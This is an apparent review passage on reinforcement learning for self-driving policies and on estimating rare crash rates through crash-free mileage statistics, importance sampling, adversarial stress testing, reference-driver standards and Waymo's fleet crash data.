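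The share of scenes with an at-fault collision more than doubled for TransFuser, one of the two camera policies, but its overall score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and the distance between infractions grew from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres. Da Col and colleagues explain that the retrained policy drives farther, so the distance between collisions hardly changed. AlpaSim also stops scoring at the first failure, so a car that leaves the road early cannot collide later. The retrained policy left the road about half as often, which gave it more chances to collide.

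The teacher's results depended heavily on the test. It drove 3.17 kilometres between infractions on Waymo's scenes in PufferDrive and 1.75 kilometres on different scenes in AlpaSim. That distance fell to 0.78 kilometres when an ordinary controller followed the teacher's planned path, instead of the teacher's steering and acceleration being used directly.

Da Col and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language driving model from NVIDIA. It had at-fault collisions in 4.8 per cent of the 441 AlpaSim scenes and drove 0.92 kilometres between infractions, the best results among the camera policies. Because they tested only the finished model, their comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the model's size and its much larger training set. Each decision took 0.94 seconds, long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel more than 9 metres.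 Da Col and colleagues consider the model too slow for real-time driving.

### Collision signals and small samples

Xiaomi's reward penalizes danger before a crash happens. It contains a term for the time to collision t, in seconds:

$$r=-\max\!\Big(0,\ \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{3-t}{1.5}\Big)\Big)$$

The penalty term is 0 at 3 seconds or more, −0.5 at 2.25 seconds, and −1 at 1.5 seconds or less. The total reward also covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

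The Xiaomi results come from 1,000 test scenes, so the collision rates of 1.2 and 0.4 per cent mean 12 and 4 collisions. If both policies were equally likely to crash, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The two policies made almost the same progress, so the retrained policy did not avoid collisions by standing still. But the same world model generated both the training and the test. If it makes merging cars brake too readily, the policy can learn to depend on this and still pass the test.

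Gao, Zhang and colleagues used imitation learning to choose the path and reinforcement learning only to choose the speed. Their reward deducts 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. It adds at most 1 point for completing the planned path.

For each recorded moment, the program tries 32 speeds and calculates the total reward for each. It then subtracts the average of the 32 totals and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose one speed leads to a crash and a total of −30, while the other 31 speeds each lead to a total of 0. After rescaling, the crash counts as −5.57 and every other speed as 0.18. These numbers would be the same if the crash had led to a total of −3,000.

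Rescaling keeps a single crash from dominating an update, the problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described for very large penalties. But it also means that a larger penalty only makes differences in progress between the safe speeds count for less, without making training react more strongly to the crash. If none of the 32 speeds leads to a crash, the collision penalty has no effect.

Adding a collision penalty roughly halved the collision rate in the tests, from 8.3 per kilometre with a reward that measured only the distance from the recorded drive to 4.1. Adding penalties for crossing lane markings lowered the rate to 2.1, and adding a reward for progress lowered it to 0.9. Part of the last improvement may come from the car covering more distance for each collision.

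These rates come from only ten Bench2Drive routes, which total less than a kilometre if they are of typical length, so the final rate could reflect a single collision. On the full set of routes, Gao, Zhang and colleagues report a driving score of 78.7, compared with 44.5 for the imitation policy they started from, but they do not report a collision rate.

The predicted traffic was also imperfect. When the researchers made the car brake suddenly or pull out unexpectedly, other vehicles ran into it in 70 of 200 cases. Training with reactive traffic still lowered the collision rate on the ten routes from 2.0 to 0.9 per kilometre.

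### A higher score with more collisions

In SafeAlign-VLA, reinforcement learning improved the overall score but made at-fault collisions more common. Tian and colleagues first trained their model on recorded driving, dangerous examples and safer alternatives, then added a standard form of reinforcement learning. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.8 to 98.4, and the time-to-collision score fell from 98.4 to 96.1. The progress score rose from 80.4 to 81.6, and the combined score from 88.3 to 88.5.

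Much of the reward came from NAVSIM's combined score for a path:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A serious collision sets the score for that scene to zero, but because scores are averaged over many scenes, better progress in other scenes can make up for it. A gain of 1.2 points in progress raises the average by about half a point, enough to offset a fall of roughly half a point in the collision score.

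Tian and colleagues reversed part of the drop in safety scores by comparing each path with one safe and one dangerous example. This raised the collision score to 98.6 and the time-to-collision score to 98.1, both still slightly below their values before reinforcement learning. NAVSIM simulates only the next few seconds of a planned path, so these scores do not measure how often the model would crash over a whole drive.

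### Learning from recordings without further driving

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator. It estimates the future reward of actions that nobody in the recordings took, and these estimates can be far too high. Recordings also contain few crashes. A designer can assign the same low total reward to every recorded failure, but this teaches the policy nothing about kinds of failure missing from the data.

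Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, point out that a path can be common in the recordings and still not fit the traffic around it. Suppose a recorded driver waited on a slip road while a lorry passed at a steady speed. Pulling out is an ordinary manoeuvre, but lorries rarely keep a steady speed when someone pulls out just ahead of them. The mismatch is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(\text{lorry's movement}\mid\text{car waits})}{p(\text{lorry's movement}\mid\text{car pulls out})}$$

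If the lorry's movement is ten times as likely when the car waits, Δ is about 2.3. Training penalizes a new path when Δ exceeds a tolerance.

Selim and colleagues call their mismatch penalty a constraint, but it limits how far the policy departs from recorded interactions, not how often it crashes. They also give it a fixed weight rather than using a Lagrange multiplier. In difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, imitation scored 68.2, offline reinforcement learning 70.1, and the version with the mismatch penalty 72.9. With replayed traffic, all three scored between 78.3 and 78.8. They report no collision rates for these comparisons. Their tests with a real lorry on a snow-covered track show only that the policy could carry out the manoeuvres.

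On nuPlan's standard validation scenes, their policy scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 84.3 with reactive traffic. CaRL, which trained in a simulator with simple penalties, scored 91.3 and 90.6. The comparison is consistent with a policy learning to deal with reacting drivers by practising with them, although the two policies also differ in other ways.

Recordings of human drivers taking over can be used to train a driving policy without a crash penalty. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 such recordings from cars in Chinese cities. Drivers sometimes intervene too late or unnecessarily, so the researchers shifted the corrections to earlier moments and trained a second network to choose between the shifted corrections and other possible paths. The driving policy then learned to copy the chosen paths. Its success rate in reconstructed scenes rose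 from 70.9 to 81.6 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for copying what the drivers did. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, and the success rate does not translate into a tolerated crash rate.

### Penalties compared with cost limits

Simple penalties let developers train on vast amounts of driving, so the rarity of crashes is less of an obstacle to learning. Even if Gigaflow's policy had been as safe throughout training as it was at the end, its 1.6 billion kilometres of driving would have included about 500 incidents. A constrained method could also learn from those incidents, but none of these studies trains one on a comparable amount of driving. Some large penalty-based systems may therefore have lower violation rates because of the scale of their training rather than the penalties.

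A cost limit lets the developer choose the tolerated rate before training. With penalties, the developer learns the rate only afterwards, as with Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres. If the rate is too high, the developer can raise the weights and train again, doing slowly and by hand what a Lagrange multiplier does automatically. Neither approach is certain to work. The Tartu vehicles left the road equally often at all weights above 0.25, and on such a plateau a multiplier would keep rising without reducing the cost.

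SafeAlign-VLA provides the best reason to limit collisions separately instead of including them in the combined score. A limit set at the collision rate before reinforcement learning would have ruled out a policy whose extra progress came with more collisions. Collisions in about 1 per cent of scenes are also frequent enough to estimate their rate during training, whereas one crash per million kilometres is too rare.

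A limit also restricts only the events it counts, so it can miss other unsafe behavior. If the Tartu researchers had set a limit of zero on crossing red stop lines, the car that drove around the line through the oncoming lane would still have met it.

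## Testing for rare crashes before release

Testers have to find out how often a finished policy crashes, whether it was trained with penalties or with a cost limit. Before release the policy has no road record, and serious crashes are so rare that even a large test fleet may not have one. Testers can count crash-free miles anyway, make dangerous situations more common in simulation, search for failures directly, or compare the policy with a model of a good driver.

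### What a crash-free test proves

If a policy crashes with probability p on each mile, and the miles are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving n miles without a crash. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean test rules out every crash rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

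Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher than this, a self-driving fleet has to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Testing injury or crash rates takes fewer miles because injuries and crashes are more common.

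| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

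The 275 million miles are a minimum because they are enough only if no deaths occur. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one contributor accepts the arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a developer with 100,000 cars on public roads has in effect already released the system. Any human drivers supervising the cars would also prevent some of the crashes the test is meant to count.

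By the same formula, a policy that completes a typical simulator test of 1,000 one-kilometre episodes without crashing could still have a crash rate as high as 3 per 1,000 kilometres. That is about six times the rate of the drunk teenage driver whom Knox and colleagues used as a benchmark. Showing that a policy matches the human rate of reported crashes takes about 2.5 million crash-free kilometres.

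Even this weak conclusion requires independent episodes that resemble real traffic. If the 1,000 episodes are 100 near-identical repetitions of each of ten scenes, the test shows only that the policy can handle those ten scenes.

### Making crashes more common and correcting for it

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but simply running a simulator for longer is also inefficient. If a fraction p of runs ends in a crash, n runs contain about np crashes, and the relative error of the measured crash rate is

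$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}\ \approx\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a crash probability with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes. If the probability is 10⁻⁶ per run, this takes 100 million runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) estimates that the probability of a crash at any single time step is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁹, the tester needs 100 billion steps.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and then gives each crash a smaller weight. Suppose that a policy crashes only when the car ahead brakes very hard. This happens in one run out of 10,000, and the policy then crashes one time in 100, so the crash probability is 10⁻⁶. A tester can make the car ahead brake very hard in every run, which causes a crash in 1 per cent of runs. Hard braking is now 10,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as only 1/10,000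 of a crash. From 10,000 runs with 100 crashes, the estimate is

$$\frac{100\times 10^{-4}}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}$$

The relative error is again 10 per cent, but the test took 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

In general, let f(x) be the probability of a scenario x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the average, over all n runs, of

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ crashes}]\times\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

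The first factor is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the weight. The saving in test runs is largest when all crashes have the same weight, as in the braking example, and it grows as crashes get rarer. If 1 per cent of test runs crash, all with equal weights, the test cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 10,000 when the real crash probability is 10⁻⁶, but only by a factor of 10 when it is 10⁻³.

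*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) compares plain sampling with importance sampling in a simple model of one car following another. The starting positions were calculated to be safe if the following car could brake at 8 m/s². The simulated car braked at only 3 m/s², so it crashed from a small set of positions near the edge of the supposedly safe region. With 100 times as many samples, the error of plain sampling shrank to about a tenth of its earlier size, and that of importance sampling to about a hundredth. The experiment also illustrates how a test can expose a wrong assumption in a safety calculation, although real traffic has many more variables than this model.

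### When the weights are wrong

If f(x), the tester's model of real traffic, has drivers braking very hard in one run out of 10,000, but real drivers do so in one out of 1,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error, because it comes from f(x).

The test can also miss a whole class of crashes. Suppose that half of a policy's crash probability comes from hard braking and half from vehicles that cut in. The test makes hard braking common but makes fatal cut-ins 100 times rarer than in real traffic. Most tests of 10,000 runs then contain about 100 braking crashes and no cut-in crashes. The estimate is half the true crash probability, with an apparent error of only 10 per cent.

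About one test in 20,000 contains a cut-in crash. That crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 1 per cent, 10,000 times the true rate. The method's estimates are correct on average over all possible tests, but a tester normally runs only one. If the test cannot generate a fatal cut-in, the estimate is too low even on average.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this failure in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a car overtaking two others, one of which might pull out in front of it. A tester has to know what is dangerous for the tested car to decide which manoeuvres to make more frequent, but can't know this before the test, so Yang and colleagues used a simple driver model as a stand-in. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the true rate,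 probably because the test left out situations that were dangerous only for the tested car.

They corrected this by combining three stand-ins, with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, and they adjusted the share of each to suit the tested car. The table shows how many runs they needed to reduce the estimate's relative uncertainty to 30 per cent.

| Tested car | Plain simulation | Three stand-ins in equal shares | Shares adjusted to the car |
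|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| The same model with other settings | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

The adjustment took fewer than 50,000 extra runs. For the learned policy, the best mixture was 65 per cent normal and 33 per cent conservative, so no single stand-in resembled it closely. Such a mismatch is more likely for learned policies because they can have weaknesses that no hand-written driver model shares.

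Yang and colleagues could tell the estimate was wrong because they had also run more than 100 million plain simulations. A tester who uses importance sampling to avoid those runs can't make that comparison. Repeating the test with different stand-ins and comparing the estimates can reveal a problem, but the estimates will agree on a wrong value if the stand-ins all miss the same kinds of crashes.

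### Trained traffic and a real car on a track

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around the tested car. These vehicles learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, so the tested car meets emergencies much more often than it would on the road. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes the method.

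Training such traffic is difficult for the same reason that testing is. Almost nothing in an ordinary drive affects whether it ends in a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. Yang and colleagues used a similar method and joined up the remaining steps. If only 10 of a drive's 1,000 steps are dangerous, the learning signal from a crash passes back through 10 steps instead of 1,000.

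Changing only a few decisions also keeps the weights from varying too widely. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios f/g for every altered decision. If a tester doubles the probability of 40 decisions in one drive, its weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², while a drive with one doubled decision has a weight of one half. When weights differ this much, a few drives determine most of the estimate.

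The university says the method reduces the required test miles by 99.99 per cent, a factor of 10,000, though its headline gives a factor of 1,000. Yang and colleagues found savings by factors of 27 to 46. The experiments used different traffic scenes and tested different cars, so a saving measured in one does not carry over to another.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two closed tracks in Michigan, an urban one in Ann Arbor and a motorway one in Ypsilanti. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, so a failure injured nobody. This kind of test includes the real car's steering, brakes and delays, but it doesn't show how well the car perceives traffic, because cameras and lidar can't detect virtual vehicles. The researchers mainly varied moving objects and road geometry, with weather as a possible extension, according to *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*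 by NSF, the US agency that helped fund the work.

Some of the same researchers later tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the program crashes once every 332 miles in simulated city traffic (3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile). This is about 1,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver (3 × 10⁻⁶). The researchers also found that the program could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. They reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

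A crash rate this high is easy to measure, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. At the human rate, 100 crashes would take 33 million miles, and the weights would have to be reliable for much rarer events. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a dangerous program, but not whether it can confirm that a program is very safe.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

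To improve a policy, developers need examples of how it fails. *Adaptive stress testing* finds them by training an adversary that controls everything around the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the amount of error added to the car's measurements.

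The adversary loses points at every step for unusual actions. If the run ends without a failure, it loses another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It stops losing points as soon as it causes a failure, so its best strategy is to cause one with the most ordinary actions possible.

Corso and colleagues used the standard method to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian got too close to a car that had already stopped. Adding a reward for failures unlike the earlier ones produced more variety. In four cases a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the rear car followed the front one too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

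They also tested a version that uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to discard crashes that were not the car's fault. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly, under the RSS rules, for more than a set share of the drive. In a scene with one pedestrian, most collisions found by the standard method involved no improper response. With the RSS condition, the car responded improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, measurement errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

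This condition saves engineers from studying crashes that no driver could prevent, but it also discards some that a better driver could have avoided, for example by swerving.

The number of failures found is not a crash rate. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the crash rate as a sum over all dangerous scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{crash rate}=\sum_{x\ \text{dangerous}}P(x)$$

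A list of failures doesn't include their probabilities. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a million others have a probability of 10⁻¹² each. Together, the others contribute 10⁻⁶, a thousand times as much as the most likely one. A developer could fix the most likely failure and leave the crash rate almost unchanged.

The ranking by likelihood is also approximate. Corso and colleagues penalize each action by its distance from normal behaviour, measured roughly in standard deviations. One action at three standard deviations gets a penalty of 3, while five actions at one standard deviation get a total penalty of 5. But if the deviations follow a normal distribution, likelihood depends on the squares of these distances, and the five small deviations are about seven times as likely as the single large one.

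In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian in CARLA to come closer to a car than the RSS distance. They then calculated the probability that the car meets the safety requirement by dividing the number of runs that met it by the total. The result depends on how long the pedestrian trains, because it acts at random at first and becomes more dangerous later. If the tester stops after 2,000 runs instead of 10,000, the car will probably look safer. The pedestrian could also move at up to 10 metres per second, which is sprinting speed, and the calculation does not give less weight to runs where it moves that fast.

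The adversarial pedestrian earned 2 points for every step it was too close to the car but nothing for a collision, which ended the run. It could therefore earn more by staying close than by getting hit. Adversaries, like driving policies, can exploit a badly designed reward.

In the search described in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the adversary learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. This result is useful if the developer claims the car can drive in fog. If fog is outside the car's operational design domain, the developer needs to check that the car recognizes fog in time and stops somewhere safe.

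### Comparing the policy with a reference driver

Since some crashes are unavoidable, testers need a standard for deciding which ones a policy should have prevented. One standard is a *reference driver*, a model of how quickly a good human driver would notice a danger and how hard they would brake. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model of a "competent and careful" human driver to separate avoidable from unavoidable cut-ins.

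For example, suppose a vehicle pulls into the lane ahead and is 8 metres per second slower than the tested car. The reference driver responds after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, this driver needs a gap of

$$8\times 1+\frac{8^2}{2\times 7}\approx 12.6\ \text{m}$$

The tested car must avoid a collision if the vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead, but is not required to at 10 metres, because the reference driver, who responds in one second, could not avoid that collision either. A car that responds in 0.4 seconds and brakes as hard as the reference driver needs only 7.8 metres, so it can prevent some crashes that the standard does not require it to avoid. The result depends heavily on the assumed response time. If the reference driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, they would need 16.6 metres, and a car that hit a vehicle cutting in at 15 metres would no longer fail the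 test.

Waymo has applied a similar idea to real crashes by reconstructing fatal ones from the area around Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software driving one of the vehicles. It also simulated an unimpaired reference driver who always watches the developing conflict, and reported that its software avoided more of the crashes than this driver did. This is a stricter test than a comparison with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

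Reconstructed human crashes include situations that drivers handled badly, but leave out those that people handle easily and a learned policy might not, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. When the software replaces a driver who was speeding or ran a red light, it can avoid the crash just by obeying the law. Avoiding a crash this way is a benefit, but it is weak evidence of how the software responds to an emergency.

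Liu, Yan and colleagues based their standard on recordings of human driving instead of a single model driver. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of recordings and measured how hard the drivers behind braked. For each test case, they calculated the braking needed to avoid a collision. They classed a case as high-risk if it required harder braking than 99 per cent of the recorded drivers used, and as infeasible if it required harder braking than any of them used. But drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a car may still be able to avoid a collision in some cases classed as infeasible, especially if it responds faster than a person.

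The test's 14 types of scenario cover 71.5 per cent of crash types in city driving. Autoware passed six of them according to the abstract, but eight according to the introduction. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving software passed both scenarios that the researchers tried on a track.

The researchers ran each case three times, and a policy failed the whole set of cases if it collided in any run. This rule is stricter for larger sets. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of runs passes a set of ten cases 74 per cent of the time, but a set of 100 cases only 5 per cent of the time. Pass rates for scenarios with different numbers of cases are therefore not directly comparable.

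Scenario tests also start after the dangerous situation has arisen, so they cannot measure how often a policy gets into one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot. It may respond perfectly when the other driver cuts in, but it meets more cut-ins than it should. A car that brakes sharply can also avoid one collision and cause another behind it. The researchers therefore combine scenario tests with a crash-rate test in continuous traffic.

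They also cite a finding that more than 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, testing only extreme cases would miss most of the situations in which these cars crash. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on this group's traffic simulator, adds that predefined scenarios cannot provide a crash rate, because their proportions in a test don't match those in real traffic.

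### How far to trust the simulator

Every simulated crash rate depends on how the simulated people drive, especially on their rare lapses and extreme manoeuvres, which precede most crashes. A driver model can closely match average speeds and gaps and still be wrong about the behaviour that causes crashes.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two ways to model how far drivers deviate from their expected behaviour. A normal distribution produced simulated crash rates significantly below the real ones. A *shifted power law*, which makes large deviations much more common, produced rates that did not differ significantly from the real ones for either human drivers or automated vehicles. A deviation above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three under a normal distribution, but only 16 times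 rarer under a power law whose tail falls with the fourth power of the deviation.

A match between the simulated and real overall crash rates is useful evidence, but errors in the simulator can cancel each other. A simulator that produces too many rear-end collisions and too few collisions at junctions may still have the right total. It will overestimate crashes for a policy that mainly has trouble in queues and underestimate them for one that is bad at turning across oncoming traffic. Testers need to compare each common type of crash separately, and there may be too few real crashes of the rarest types to compare.

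Simulated sensors cause a similar problem. If a perception network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in real images but only one in 10,000 in simulated images, a simulated test underestimates crashes from missed pedestrians by a factor of ten. Testers can measure this gap by running the same network on real and simulated images of the same scenes. If the policy receives exact positions instead of images, testers have to add realistic perception errors or measure them separately.

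Track runs are another way to check a simulator. Suppose the real car brakes at 7 m/s² on some surface and the simulated car at 8 m/s². From 15 m/s, the real car stops in 16.1 metres and the simulated one in 14.1. Ten braking runs are probably enough to detect this difference. Comparing only whether the car crashed is much less informative. If the simulator and the track agree in 30 runs out of 30, they could still disagree in up to 10 per cent of such situations, by the same 3/n rule. No practical number of track runs can directly confirm a simulated crash probability of 10⁻⁶.

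Testing is also harder because a policy trained by reinforcement learning may exploit errors in the simulator. Suppose that simulated drivers give way in 99 per cent of tight merges, real drivers give way in 90 per cent, and a crash follows whenever they don't. A policy that attempts a tight merge in one drive out of 100 would then crash in 0.01 per cent of simulated drives and 0.1 per cent of real ones.

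During training, the policy then learns that tight merges save time, and it attempts one in every five drives on average. Its crash rate rises to 0.2 per cent in simulation and 2 per cent on the road. The simulator underestimates the crash rate by a factor of ten both before and after this training, but the gap grows from 0.09 to 1.8 percentage points because the policy has learned to make the merges that the simulator gets wrong. The Tartu policy that drove around the end of a stop line relied on its map in a similar way.

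A test in the training simulator can't reveal such an error, so at least part of the test needs a different simulator with separately developed traffic. Gigaflow's policy, for example, had incidents far more often among other simulated drivers than among copies of itself. Feng suggests that the trained adversarial vehicles developed for testing could also speed up training. But a policy trained against the same adversaries that later test it may learn their particular behaviour instead of learning to drive more safely, so the developer would then need new adversaries for the final test.

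### After the policy is retrained

Crash-free miles are evidence about the policy that drove them, but not necessarily about a retrained version, because retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in any situation, including ones unrelated to the fault the developer wanted to fix. Karunakaran and colleagues note that every software change undermines the evidence collected so far. Kalra and Paddock note that verifying changes in performance takes many millions of miles. If a fleet gets a new policy halfway to 275 million miles, the developer can't simply count the first half towards the total.

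For a new policy, the developer has to repeat the scenario tests and the crash-rate estimate. They also need to recheck which situations to make more frequent, because that choice was based on what was dangerous for the old policy. An estimate can fail when the test traffic suits a different car, as Yang and colleagues' did. The developer also has to search for new failures from scratch, since rerunning the old failures shows only whether the new policy still has them.

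Developers can reuse some evidence after retraining a policy. Recordings of human traffic remain valid if the car drives in the same places, and so do measurements of braking distances if the hardware has not changed. A proof about a safety filter still holds if the filter and its assumptions are the same. But developers must remeasure how often the filter intervenes, because the new policy may rely on it more.

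Running both policies through the same dangerous scenes makes the comparison more informative. Suppose the old policy crashes in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 90. The new policy may have avoided 60 of the old crashes and caused 50 new ones. If both policies were equally safe in these scenes, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in ten, so the drop from 100 to 90 is weak evidence of improvement. The 50 new crashes are worth examining regardless of the total, because they may share a defect that the old policy did not have.

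Repeatedly retraining and retesting a policy makes a wrong approval more likely. Suppose a release test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a policy whose crash rate is exactly at the unacceptable limit. If a developer tests 20 such policies in turn, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reusing scenes favours policies that happen to suit them, so the developer should reserve a separate set for release decisions. The release test also has to become stricter with each new attempt, or the stated 95 per cent confidence no longer applies to the policy that finally passes.

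## Crash records and recalls of driverless fleets

Once a fleet drives on public roads without human drivers, its developer can count crashes instead of estimating them. The count reflects how real sensors, brakes and people behave, which a simulator can get wrong. But it measures the whole system's safety, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning or any particular constraint made the cars safe.

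### What a fleet's record measures

The robotaxi company Waymo has published the largest record. Its safety data page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page gives crash rates for the automated driving system as a whole and does not separate parts trained by reinforcement learning from parts trained by imitation or written by hand. Waymo's recall reports identify the software release and the faulty behaviour, but not the training method. Waymo researchers combined imitation with a crash penalty in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, but they tested that policy in simulation, and the study does not establish which policy the taxis use.

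Even a full account of the training would not show how much the policy contributes to the system's safety. Suppose one policy proposes a dangerous action every 1,000 miles and its safety filter misses one in 1,000 of them. Another policy proposes one every 10,000 miles, and its filter misses one in 100. Both systems let through one dangerous action per million miles, although the first policy proposes them ten times as often.

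Waymo's operations also affect its record. The company decides where and in what weather the cars drive, and staff can remotely give a car extra information in unusual situations. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, so a more dangerous new release might barely change the overall rate. If earlier releases had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 260 million miles, and a new one had two and a half times that rate, 1.5, over the remaining 11.3 million, the combined rate would be 0.64.

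### Waymo compared with human drivers

The table shows Waymo's results on surface streets and excludes freeways. The intervals reflect random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
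| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last interval is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

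In one of the two main adjustments to the human benchmark, Waymo raises the injury rate because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. If it does this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark is about 2.56, and the reduction against that benchmark is 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

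Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles there should be compared with 4.8. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the weighting does not account for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

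The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo car hits another car, only one of the two belongs to the fleet, so the fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

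An earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. Waymo's vehicles had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85 per cent below the benchmark of 2.80. Waymo's rate has since risen to 0.67, but the earlier figure is based on only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites covers 56.7 million miles, and the data page applies the same methods to newer data.

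The reductions differ greatly by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from the human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

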